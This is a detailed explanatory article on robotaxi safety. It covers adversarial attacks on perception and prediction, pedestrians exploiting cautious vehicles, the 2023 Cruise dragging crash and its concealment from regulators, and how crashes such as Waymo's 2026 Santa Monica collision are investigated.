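An attacker can also mislead a vehicle's forecast while leaving every sensor reading correct. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes a scenario in which someone drives near an automated vehicle along a carefully chosen path, so that the vehicle predicts a lane change that never happens. The path stays within a metre of a normal one, and its speed and acceleration stay within the range of ordinary traffic.

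The attacks raised the average prediction error by 167% across three prediction networks and three sets of recorded traffic. In 62.2% of attacks, the forecast shifted by more than half a lane, enough to change what the vehicle does. On one dataset, that share fell from 53.6% for a single forecast to 22% when the attacker had to mislead the vehicle for three seconds. In one simulated case, the vehicle braked at 12 metres per second squared, which could cause a rear-end collision. In *AdvDO*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) also produced collisions in simulation using realistic paths.

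Zhang and colleagues noticed that the misleading paths changed acceleration unusually often, and built a detector for this. It caught 88% of them but also flagged 27% of normal paths, because some ordinary drivers also change acceleration often. If one driver in 100,000 were an attacker, the detector would flag about 27,000 innocent drivers for each attacker. In their design, the system only smooths a flagged path before predicting, so a false alarm makes the prediction somewhat less accurate but does not trigger the brakes.

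Training on misleading paths is another option. In *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) improved predictions under attack by 46% but made them 3% worse in normal traffic. A company has to weigh that loss carefully, since nearly all its driving is in normal traffic. This research is also useful for safety in general, because a careless driver might happen to follow the same path that an attacker would choose to mislead the network.

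### From test site to street

The studies differ greatly in how close they come to a vehicle in service:

| Attack | On recorded data or in simulation | Physical tests |
|---|---|---|
| Altered sign | Research networks | Images from a moving car; four production models at 5 mph in a car park |
| Misleading text | Research driving systems and edited photographs | A small robotic vehicle |
| False object in lidar | Braking and waiting in Apollo's simulator | A laser aimed at a lidar |
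| Object removed from lidar | A simulated collision at a crossing | Vehicles at 5 km/h, one of them running Autoware on a closed road |
| Object hidden from camera and lidar | Simulated collisions with Apollo | A lidar on a vehicle; both sensors in miniature |
| Misleading path | Hard braking and simulated collisions | None |

None of these studies attacked a robotaxi fleet on public roads, and there appears to be no publicly documented case of anyone else doing so with these methods. That is somewhat reassuring, but *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds* notes that the points added by some attacks look statistically the same as real ones. A company that examined only the stored points might record such an attack as an unexplained perception error.

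A missed object also doesn't always lead to a crash. *SoK* (2025), a review that traces attacks from the sensor to the vehicle's behaviour, finds that removing an object from the lidar data causes a collision only if the system relies mainly on lidar, the attack is nearly continuous and the object is close. The people who have stopped robotaxis on city streets used much simpler methods.

### Taking advantage of a car that always yields

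Adam Millard-Ball, an urban planning researcher, analysed the encounter at a crossing as a game of chicken in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018). Both sides would like to go first, and both lose if neither gives way. With invented numbers, and the pedestrian's payoff first in each pair:

| | Car yields | Car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | 1, 0 | −100, −10 |
| Pedestrian waits | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

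If the car yields, the pedestrian does better by crossing. If it drives on, he does much better by waiting. His choice therefore depends on *q*, the probability that the car will not stop:

$$(1-q)\times 1 + q\times(-100) > 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q < \frac{1}{101}$$

Suppose one human driver in 20 fails to stop for a pedestrian who steps into the road, because of distraction, drink or impatience. Pedestrians will then wait. But if they learn that a robotaxi fails to stop only once in 1,000 times, they will cross in front of it. Each improvement in the vehicle's perception makes this safer for them. The company cannot deter them by making its cars unpredictable, because that would mean deliberately letting some of the cars hit people.

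Millard-Ball concludes that automated vehicles could help make city centres more pedestrian-friendly, but that this disadvantage in traffic could also slow their adoption. The vehicle may get as stuck as the freezing robot, but because people are deliberately holding it up.

The game leaves out that many people wait out of courtesy or because the law requires it, and that a pedestrian has to trust that this particular car has detected him. It also leaves out stopping distance. At 12 metres per second, the vehicle in the earlier example needs 21.6 metres to stop, so someone who steps out 15 metres ahead may be hit however cautious the software is. A person who has learned to expect robotaxis to always yield could misjudge this, so pedestrians' reliance on the car's caution is a safety problem as well as a nuisance.

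People have clearly used this caution in individual cases, though these do not show how pedestrians in general behave. Three cases occurred in San Francisco. In July 2023, activists who opposed the expansion of robotaxi services placed traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise vehicles, which stopped and did not move until someone removed the cone. In February 2024, a crowd in Chinatown surrounded an empty Waymo vehicle and set it on fire. In September 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo robotaxi and asked the passenger for her phone number while the car waited for them to move.

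Using the cone falls between attacking the vehicle's sensing and exploiting its caution. The sensors correctly detected the cone, but the road ahead was clear and a human driver would have got out and removed it. The two men didn't need to deceive the vehicle. A human driver might have edged forward, sounded the horn or reversed, though each of these carries some risk of injuring someone. Remote assistance staff, who guide vehicles from an operations centre, can call the police or suggest another route, but they can't clear a person out of the way. A company that makes its vehicles more assertive accepts more risk to people who are in the road for innocent reasons, because the software can't reliably distinguish them from people who are blocking the vehicle deliberately.

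### What the cybersecurity rules require

Under ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, engineers list what an attacker could damage and how, then rate each threat by the harm it would do and how feasible it is. Feasibility depends on factors such as the time, expertise and equipment required. The engineers use these ratings to decide whether to remove, reduce, share or accept each risk.

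The feasibility of an attack has to be reassessed over time, even if the vehicle hasn't changed. For example, designing stickers that make a vehicle misread a stop sign takes expertise, so the first feasibility rating may be low. Once someone publishes a pattern that works, anyone with a printer can use it, and the rating has to go up.

UN Regulation 155 makes this kind of work compulsory in many countries. It has been in force since 2021 under the 1958 Agreement, and the European Union has applied it to all new vehicles since July 2024. Manufacturers must run a cybersecurity management system, monitor attacks on their vehicles and report to the approval authority at least once a year. In the United States, NHTSA's vehicle cybersecurity guidance is voluntary.

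Most of the threats that the regulation lists involve servers, messages, software updates and connections to the vehicle, although it also mentions interference with sensors. Deceiving the model with a printed sign or a strangely shaped cone doesn't require breaking into any system. The sensor works as designed, and the weakness is in what the network has learned. ISO 21448 covers that kind of weakness but leaves cybersecurity threats to other standards. Unless a company makes someone responsible for both areas, each team may assume that the other has dealt with this kind of deception. A person who blocks a robotaxi by standing in front of it doesn't fit well under either the regulation or ISO 21448. The safety case can still cover this behavior if it includes an assumption about how often people block the vehicles and a count that shows when the assumption is no longer true.

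In the vehicle itself, the main technical defences are comparing sensors and checking consistency over time. Both require a choice about which error to risk. If the vehicle brakes whenever either the camera or the lidar reports a person, an attacker has to deceive both to hide someone, but only one to cause a needless stop. If it brakes only when both agree, the reverse is true. Similarly, if the system remembers objects for longer after it stops detecting them, an attacker will find it harder to hide a real object briefly, but a false object will also affect the vehicle for longer. At city speeds, remembering a pedestrian is usually safer, but a false stop on a motorway can itself cause a serious crash.

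### Why ordinary failure rates don't carry over

Suppose a fleet has passed 10 million stop signs and missed ten, a failure rate of one in a million. Suppose also that a certain pattern of stickers would make its software miss a sign 85% of the time, and that no vandal has ever produced that pattern by chance. If someone puts the pattern on a sign that 200 of the fleet's vehicles pass each day, the fleet can expect 170 misses a day, 17 times its previous total.

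The fleet's original figure was correct, but it was an average over what traffic happened to present. If situation *x* occurs with frequency *p*(*x*) and the software fails in it with probability *e*(*x*), then

$$\text{ordinary rate} = \sum_x p(x)\,e(x), \qquad \text{rate under attack} = \max_{x \in A} e(x)$$

where *A* contains the situations an attacker is able to create. A situation that almost never occurs contributes almost nothing to the first figure and can determine the second. More miles improve the estimate of the first without revealing much about the second. The same gap affects the log of surprises and the margins from conformal prediction. Something similar happens without any attacker when a driving policy in training learns to exploit errors in its simulator.

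Attackers can also cause errors more reliably than chance does, because they can practise on a copy of the system and repeat what works. Every vehicle with the same software is likely to share the weakness they find. A company therefore needs evidence from people who know how its defences work and try to defeat the system. Zhang and colleagues assumed that attackers had this knowledge when they tested their own remedies, which reduced the error but did not remove it.

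Such tests show that a particular attack failed, but not that every attack will. Attack success rates in tests can also overstate the danger on the road, as the fall from 51.6% to 6.67% on production cars suggests. A defensible claim in a safety case would specify the attack, the attacker's knowledge and equipment, the speed and the distance. The company would have to retest the claim after each change to the sensors or software.

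## San Francisco, 2023: a robotaxi that lost track of the person beneath it

Two crashes in 2023 led Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, to recall its driving system, though nobody was trying to deceive the software in either one. In March, one of its cars ran into a bus because the software relied on a guess about a part of the bus that the sensors could no longer detect. In October, another car hit a pedestrian, misjudged where on the car it had hit her, and dragged her along the road.

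### A bus with a hidden front half

On 23 March an articulated bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint, pulled out from a stop in front of a driverless Cruise car. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), filed as recall 23E-029, the software had detected both sections, but as the bus moved into the car's lane, the rear section blocked the view of the front one. When the bus slowed down, the software predicted its motion as if the hidden front section were still moving forward and the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late. The car hit the bus at about 10 mph, according to Cruise's *Why we do AV recalls*.

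The rear section of the bus was in plain view and slowing, which should have been enough to infer that the front was slowing too, since the two sections are joined. A tracker that drops hidden objects too soon may lose track of a child behind a van, but this one gave too much weight to the hidden front section and too little to the rear section it could measure. Making a system keep tracking hidden objects for longer is therefore only part of the remedy for occlusion.

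Cruise had introduced the flaw in a software release on 12 January and replaced that release two days after the crash. The recall covered 300 vehicles. A 2022 recall filing by Cruise also concerned a wrong prediction. In that case, a robotaxi braked in the middle of a left turn because its software predicted that a speeding oncoming car would turn right into its path. The other car went straight and hit it. Cruise counted one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless turns of that kind.

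### 2 October, second by second

Most of the public evidence about the October crash comes from Cruise and firms working for it. Cruise (2024) gave regulators a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on how the company had dealt with those regulators, and a redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and Cruise hired Exponent.

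At about 9:29 p.m. the empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light on the corner of Market and 5th Streets, with a human-driven Nissan in the lane to its left. After the light turned green, a woman stepped on to the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against her signal. She walked across the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. The Nissan's driver fled.

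The times below count from the moment the robotaxi touched her. The times and speeds come from Exponent, except for the first speed, which Koopman (2024) read from Exponent's graph for *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

| Seconds | The woman | The software | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | Steps on to the crosswalk | Tracks her correctly, as it has for 30 seconds | 5.5 mph |
| −4.7 | Stops in the Nissan's lane | Has predicted paths for her and the Nissan that could meet, but does not consider a collision between them | 15 mph |
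| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | Expects neither of them to enter its lane | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | Lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.55 metres ahead | Tracks her only intermittently; does not brake | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | Lies in the lane | Detects occupied space ahead; brakes and steers right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her | Registers a side impact | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | Under the car | Stops | 0 |
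| 1.83 | Under the car | Starts to pull over | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | Dragged along | Finds that the wheel readings disagree; begins to stop | Not given |
| 8.8 | Pinned | Stops for good, about 20 feet further on | 0 |

### Could the car have avoided hitting her?

In a blog post about the findings, Cruise says that its car "unavoidably struck her". Exponent says more cautiously in its summary that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the system had reacted when the Nissan hit her.

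That is hard to reconcile with a figure in the same analysis. Exponent calculates that a braking command 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi hit her would have avoided her, even allowing for the delay in the brakes. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, so the software had about 2.1 seconds to react to that first collision. Cruise redacted much of the calculation, and the missing pages may explain the caution, but the published text does not.

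Cruise has a better case if the car only had to react once she was in its lane. She landed there 0.78 seconds before contact, which left no time at all for detecting her and deciding to brake. The software took another 0.53 seconds to send the command. Exponent did not work out how much a faster reaction would have softened the impact, but a rough estimate is possible. Braking at 7.8 metres per second squared, the car would need 4.3 metres to stop from 18.4 mph (8.2 metres per second). The other 2.2 metres would cover the delay in the brakes. If the command had come 0.2 seconds after she landed, the car would have had 2.7 metres of braking before it reached her:

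$$v = \sqrt{8.2^2 - 2 \times 7.8 \times 2.7} \approx 5 \text{ m/s}$$

That is about 11 mph instead of 18.6.

Exponent also concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her, though it accepts that some drivers would have noticed the first impact and braked. It allows 2.0 to 3.0 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake, which together come to more than 2.9 seconds. Adding the two, as the NTSB's estimate for Tempe appears to have done, overstates the time needed because a car covers less ground while braking. Judging by the recorded speeds, a driver who braked 2.0 seconds after the Nissan hit her would have stopped about 3 metres short, and one who took longer than about 2.3 seconds would have hit her.

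Koopman starts earlier, with the 2.6 seconds in which the woman was crossing the robotaxi's lane. The car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph during that time because the software predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. Koopman considers this a potential violation of California law, which requires a driver approaching someone in a crosswalk to slow down or do whatever else is needed to protect them. The legal point is arguable because the prediction was correct. He makes a stronger practical point, that she might have run back in front of the accelerating robotaxi if she had seen the Nissan coming.

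An assumed limit on her movement would have covered the possibility that she would walk back into the robotaxi's lane. She stopped 0.6 seconds after leaving it, so she was about a step away. With 1.5 metres between her and the robotaxi's path, and a walking speed of 1.8 metres per second, the formula for passing a parked van allows about 8 mph. No sensible limit on walking speed covers a person thrown by a car, but a robotaxi that had slowed down because she might walk back would have been much further away when she landed.

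Cruise employees called it "unrealistic" to expect the system to track a pedestrian through such an event. Koopman objects that Exponent keeps changing the standard of comparison. Exponent accepts a system confident enough to accelerate towards a pedestrian, excuses it for not anticipating a collision between two objects it was tracking, and then compares it with a human who could not have reacted in time.

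### Why it moved again

The first impact might have happened even with a better system, but the dragging resulted from a series of errors in the software's model of where the woman and the car were.

After the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the software repeatedly lost and regained track of her. Just before the robotaxi hit her, its own body hid most of her from its lidars, which could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the Nissan's lane. The collision detector registered the impact, then used the latest track to locate it on the car. Because that track was wrong, the software placed her at the side of the car.

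Where the software placed the impact on the car helped determine what the car did next. Exponent reports that a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop. The software instead classified the impact as a less severe side impact and chose an "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulls over out of traffic. The car was already in the outermost lane and did not need to move. But the map had the wrong label for that lane's edge, so the software rejected the car's position as a stopping place, and the car set off a twentieth of a second after it had stopped.

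A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact to the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them. Other signs of a problem were available to it. The left front wheel had run over her, which set off the anti-lock brakes, and two seconds into the pullover, traction control came on because her body was resisting the car's motion.

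A mismatch between the left rear wheel and the others finally stopped the car. The system flagged this as a failed wheel-speed sensor, according to the report timeline included in writer Dan Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report. Without this further misdiagnosis, the software could have kept driving for up to 100 feet.

Taking the errors one at a time shows which of them mattered after the impact:

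| If the software had correctly recognised... | Likely result |
|---|---|
| that the object was a pedestrian | No change, because it already treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person |
| that the impact was at the front | An emergency stop, and the car stays where it is |
| that the car was already in the outermost lane | Probably no pullover |
| that a person was under the car | Unclear; the published analysis describes no check for this |

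Only a correct belief about the location of the impact would have kept the car still by design. A correct map would probably have kept it still too, but only because the car happened to be in the outermost lane. In a middle lane, an accurate map would have helped the car pull over with the woman underneath. In Tempe, the changing labels had erased the pedestrian's direction of travel. In San Francisco, once the car had hit the woman, the outcome depended on position, not on how the car labeled her.

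Even if all of these beliefs were wrong, the car could have stayed still if it had been programmed to wait for a person's assessment. Koopman recommends that a vehicle stay put after a collision until remote staff have assessed it. Cruise's remote assistance staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving by then. One of them later told a colleague that she had seen the pedestrian flung on to the bonnet and heard the bumps.

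Cruise had a reason to get its cars out of the way, since critics had attacked it for vehicles that stalled and blocked streets. Such a manoeuvre aims for what engineers call a "minimal risk condition", but as Koopman points out, the term only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Checking whether someone is under the car is worth blocking a lane for a minute or two.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. The case therefore falls largely under ISO 21448, which covers weaknesses in a system that works as designed. It also shows a gap in scenario planning, because the designers had planned for collisions but assumed that the software could locate the person when the sensors were least able to detect her.

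### What the recall repaired

On 2 November Cruise recalled 950 units of its driving system (NHTSA recall 23E-086). Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) traces the defect to the collision detection software, which could make the car pull over after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in front of it. The remedy was a software update, which Cruise says would have kept the car stationary on 2 October.

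This claim has the same weakness as Uber's rerun of the Tempe crash. The filing does not mention the mislabelled map, the lost track or the failure to account for the possibility that the Nissan would hit the woman. Cruise later wrote that it had updated the software to address "the underlying issues", but did not identify them.

The filing also estimates that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven a little over five million miles in total. If the true interval is *m* million miles and such collisions occur independently, the chance of at least one in five million miles is

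$$P = 1 - e^{-5/m}$$

This gives 39% for an interval of 10 million miles and 5% for 100 million. One event cannot settle which interval is right, but it fits the pessimistic end of the range better. The range is also less reassuring than it sounds, because if 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, an interval of 10 million miles would mean one such collision about every three and a half months.

### What Cruise told the regulators

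By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. An engineer had posted the news in the company's crisis channel at 3:45 a.m., and senior leaders discussed it before the meetings with officials began. Quinn Emanuel found that the company had planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and let it "speak for itself". Luu's timeline shows how that went on 3 October:

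| Audience | What Cruise showed | Did Cruise raise the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco mayor's office | Full video, with connection problems | No |
| NHTSA | Full video, which froze or went black at key moments; Cruise uploaded a copy that afternoon | No |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and highway patrol | Full video, according to Cruise, with connection problems | No |
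| City transport, police and fire departments | Full video, several times, without problems | No, but officials saw it and asked |
| Journalists | A clip that ended before the robotaxi hit her | No |

Cruise also called the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, and says the commission declined an offer to see the full video. The commission received the video on 19 October, after asking for information.

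The written record is worse for Cruise because a bad internet connection can't explain the omissions. Cruise's one-day and ten-day reports to NHTSA both left out the dragging. A paralegal drafted them, but Koopman notes that a deputy general counsel and the communications director had approved a draft narrative that didn't mention the dragging. Cruise first included it in the 30-day report on 2 November, and the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that General Motors had urged it to do so.

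The law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that employees had meant to mislead them. The firm interviewed no regulators and could not speak to the two remote assistance workers who had described what they saw. Smith accepts that the meetings with officials are open to interpretation, but argues that Cruise misled the public, and did so intentionally once its leaders knew the facts and did not correct their press statement. Cruise's November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors weakens the law firm's more charitable reading. In it, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000.

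On 24 October 2023 the California DMV suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars. The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Two days later Cruise paused its driverless service across the country. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024). *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) cites a news report that Cruise paid the injured woman more than $8 million. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

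Koopman thinks the concealment arguably did more than the crash to force Cruise to stop operating. It also directly hindered safety assurance. Regulators could not ask why the car had moved again until they knew that it had, and Cruise kept its fleet on the road for more than three weeks with the same collision software. On 3 October, its engineers and safety staff had asked whether to ground the cars, but Vogt and the chief operating officer said no.

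### Dallas, August 2026

A crash in Dallas on 7 August 2026 began in a similar way. Shortly after 11:30 p.m., a man was crossing Maple Avenue outside a crosswalk when a car hit him and pushed him into a Waymo robotaxi travelling in the opposite direction. He died in hospital. FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo* reports, citing police, that the driver of the first car stopped and cooperated and that the Waymo also stopped.

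Waymo says its car had detected the man and slowed to about 5 mph, and that he struck its left rear (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). If so, unlike the woman in San Francisco, he did not land in front of the car, and the robotaxi was moving at less than a third of the Cruise car's speed.

Cruise's car failed to slow down for a person in the road before anything had gone wrong. But the speed and the point of contact are Waymo's own claims, and the police account is preliminary. Neither report covers when Waymo's car began to slow, whether its software had predicted the first collision, how the software classified the impact, or how far the car travelled before it stopped. Without the vehicle's data, all that outsiders can say about its behaviour after the impact is that it stopped.

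## How failures are investigated, with the Santa Monica collision of 2026 as the example

After a robotaxi crash, the company can examine the vehicle's data within minutes, while everyone else has to ask for it. In the United States, two federal agencies and the state authorities that issue permits can demand the data, each for its own purpose. On 23 January 2026, in Santa Monica, California, a Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl crossing the road near an elementary school. She had minor injuries, and Waymo says the car braked hard before hitting her. The main dispute is whether the car was going too fast before it had anything to react to.

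### Who investigates, and with what powers

| Body | What it wants to find out | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| The company | What happened, and whether to change the software | Read all the logs, update the fleet or take it off the road |
| NTSB | Why the crash happened | Compel evidence, determine the probable cause, recommend changes |
| NHTSA | Whether the vehicles have a safety defect | Demand crash reports and data, impose fines, order a recall |
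| State permit authorities | Whether the company should keep its permit | Restrict, suspend or withdraw the permit |

The NTSB invites organisations that can help establish the facts to become parties to an investigation. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) lists two for Santa Monica, Waymo and the city's police department. Parties supply evidence and technical staff, but the NTSB alone writes the analysis and determines the probable cause. Investigators could hardly decode a company's logs without its engineers, but this means the company helps establish the facts about its own product. Independent evidence is therefore valuable, such as the school surveillance video that the NTSB obtained in Santa Monica.

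When the NTSB finishes an investigation, it publishes the probable cause and a public docket of evidence, according to its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*. It can also investigate incidents in which nobody was hit, such as the one in Austin, Texas, covered in its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports preliminary findings from that case, including that the robotaxi sent a question to remote assistance and the agent answered incorrectly.

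NHTSA usually learns of a crash from the company. Its Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Waymo told the agency about the Santa Monica collision on the day it happened. NHTSA opened an investigation on 28 January, the day Waymo filed the required report, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026).

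The Santa Monica investigation began as a preliminary evaluation, in which NHTSA gathers information and decides whether a defect seems likely enough to justify more work. If so, the agency moves to an engineering analysis, where it studies the suspected defect in more detail, including how often it occurs and how much harm it can do. NHTSA can then ask for a recall and, if the company refuses, order one. After a recall, the agency can open a recall query to examine whether the remedy worked. In November 2026 it opened one into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over safety around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) and The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

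The Santa Monica evaluation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles, all using Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, although only one of them hit anyone. Another car with the same software would probably behave the same way in the same place, whereas one human driver passing a school too fast is little evidence of how the next driver will behave.

In California, robotaxi companies need permits from both the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the Public Utilities Commission. These agencies can act quickly because they don't need a completed federal defect investigation first. The DMV suspended Cruise's permit three weeks after the San Francisco crash.

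Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers will be able to suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation, a power that belongs to the states in America. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future harm and, like the NTSB, do not assign blame. It makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Such an offence might have changed Cruise's decisions in October 2023. But the scheme is not yet fully in force, so its powers remain untested.

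### What outsiders cannot check

NHTSA publishes the crash reports it receives, but with some details missing. In a report from Atlanta reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, placeholders replace the day and the street names. According to the narrative, another car ran into the back of a stationary Waymo at 3:46 a.m. Without the location, a reader who doubted this account could not look for a witness or a traffic camera. The narrative also includes no detections, tracks or predictions.

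Koopman writes in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that video of the Santa Monica collision will probably reach NHTSA but not the public. He compares the case with one from six days earlier, in which a Zoox robotaxi hit a car door as a driver opened it. Zoox said that contact was unavoidable, but it has not released video. Koopman asks whether a careful driver would have noticed that someone had just parked, and slowed down or moved over. Without the video, outsiders cannot tell whether there were any signs of this to notice.

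They know even less about near misses. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reports a father's account of a Waymo that stopped within 13 feet (4 metres) of his two-year-old daughter after she fell in a San Francisco crosswalk. Waymo says the car would not have hit her. The father and Waymo could both be right. The car may have planned all along to stop 4 metres short, or it may have lost track of the girl when she fell and found her again just in time. A parent would be just as frightened either way. The log would show which happened, but there was no collision to report.

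### From the log to what might have happened

If investigators have the complete log, they match up the clocks of the different sensors and then use surveillance video and measurements of the street to work out where everyone was. Comparing those positions with the car's tracks shows where the world model went wrong, if it did. In an invented example, the video shows a child's head coming into view 1.3 seconds before impact, and the log has the first detection at 1.2 seconds, a predicted path into the lane at 0.7 and a brake command at 0.6. The car detected the child quickly but was slow to predict that the child would enter the lane.

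Engineers can also run the recorded sensor data through the same software again. This recovers intermediate results that the car did not store, although the timing may differ slightly from the original run. They can then try a newer version of the software, as Uber did after Tempe. A replay with new software is reliable only until that software would brake or steer differently. After that, the car would be in a different position, so the recorded images would no longer match what its cameras would capture. The engineers then have to simulate both the missing sensor data and any mistakes the software would make in interpreting them.

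*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) describes how Waymo simulates reconstructed crashes. Its simulator imitates the sensors, including their noise, and runs the perception and planning software. For the delay in each part of the system, the team used a value that the real delay exceeds only 5% of the time, which makes the simulated car a little slower to react than it would usually be. An outside engineering firm had reconstructed the crashes without knowing who would use the results or for what.

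Other people are harder to simulate than sensors. If the simulated car approaches more slowly, investigators can replay the child's recorded path, but a real child might have stopped or waited for the car to pass. Investigators also have to choose what to keep from the original scene. If they replace the robotaxi with a human driver, they can start the driver at the robotaxi's speed or at the speed a human would have chosen, and in Santa Monica the result depends heavily on that choice.

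### Two accounts of the same collision

Five days after the collision, Waymo gave its version in a blog post, *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). The NTSB published a preliminary account on 3 March.

| | Waymo | NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| Where the girl came from | Behind a tall SUV | The right rear door of the fifth car in a queue, then between that car and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead of it |
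| First detection | As soon as she began to emerge | Not given |
| Speed before braking | About 17 mph | 17 mph |
| Speed at impact | Under 6 mph | Not given |
| After the impact | Car stopped, then moved to the side of the road | Car stopped almost at once; a remote assistance agent called 911 and later directed it to the kerb |

The two accounts are compatible. The robotaxi was driving north past a queue of southbound cars, so the Suburban stood between it and the girl. But the accounts give different impressions of how predictable she was. NHTSA, which had Waymo's report by then, describes a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB's video evidence shows five cars waiting at a stop sign beside a school at about 8:30 on a Friday morning, an obvious place for a child to get out of a car.

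Santa Monica police said the child entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school*. This may matter for legal fault, but it matters less for the design of a driving system, since children near schools often cross in the wrong place.

The car hit her near its front-right headlight. She had come from its left, so she had already crossed most of its width and might have got clear if the car had arrived a few tenths of a second later. After the impact, the car stayed where it was until a person had assessed the situation, which Cruise's car had failed to do.

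If Waymo is right that its system detected her at once, the detector worked. The world model could still have been incomplete, because a car can allow for a person it has not detected. To find out, investigators would have to check two things that neither account covers: whether the system had marked the space behind the Suburban as a blind spot, and whether the planner slowed the car because of it.

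### The attentive human in Waymo's comparison

In its blog post, Waymo says its peer-reviewed model shows that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. An impact at that speed carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. Waymo does not name the model, but it was probably NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), the reference driver model the company was using at the time. Waymo (2022) presented this line of work as a way to compare its vehicles with attentive human drivers.

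A reference driver model has to specify when the human starts to react. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains that this is difficult because real traffic often offers no clear moment to measure the reaction time from. NIEON measures it from when events begin to contradict what the driver expects. For each type of conflict, analysts mark when the surprising evidence first appears and when the need to act is plain. The interval between these moments is the ramp-up time. A statistical model fitted to recordings of real driving converts the ramp-up time into a response time, which is longer when the evidence builds up slowly.

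The simulated driver then brakes. According to Scanlon and colleagues, the deceleration increases by 30 metres per second squared every second until it reaches 8.3 metres per second squared. The model also simulates swerving to either side where there is room.

Their study simulated fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, with Waymo's driving system replacing one of the original drivers. In 16 simulations, the system had to brake or swerve urgently because of someone else's mistake. It avoided 12 of those collisions and cut the risk of serious injury by 93%; NIEON avoided 10 and cut the risk by 84%. Both avoided a collision in all seven cases involving pedestrians, cyclists or head-on conflicts.

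This study compares Waymo's system with NIEON but does not check how closely NIEON matches human drivers. The evidence for that match comes from the driving data used to fit NIEON, mostly in Waymo's own research. NIEON is a demanding benchmark in one respect, because it represents a driver who is never distracted, tired or drunk, and Scanlon and colleagues say no such driver exists.

Waymo has not published the inputs behind its 14 mph figure, but a rough calculation shows how small the difference in reaction was. With NIEON's braking values, a car needs 2.1 metres to slow from 17 to 14 mph and 4.1 metres to slow from 17 to 6. If the robotaxi braked in the same way, it started about 1.9 metres earlier than the simulated human would have. At 17 mph (7.6 metres per second), that takes

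$$\frac{1.9}{7.6} \approx 0.25 \text{ seconds}$$

A computer could plausibly react a quarter of a second faster than an attentive person. But analysts have to judge when the surprise starts, and the result is sensitive to where they mark it. If they moved both marks a quarter of a second earlier, for instance because the top of the girl's head was visible over a bonnet, the attentive person would have hit her at about 6 mph too. Outsiders cannot check the marks without the video.

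### Was 17 mph too fast?

The NIEON model starts at the speed the robotaxi was already travelling. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out what a driver does beforehand to stay out of trouble, including how they deal with blocked views. In one of their simulations, NIEON started at the Waymo system's speed, which was exactly the speed limit, and did not slow down before the crash. The human driver in the real collision had been going slightly below the limit, so the simulated collision was slightly worse.

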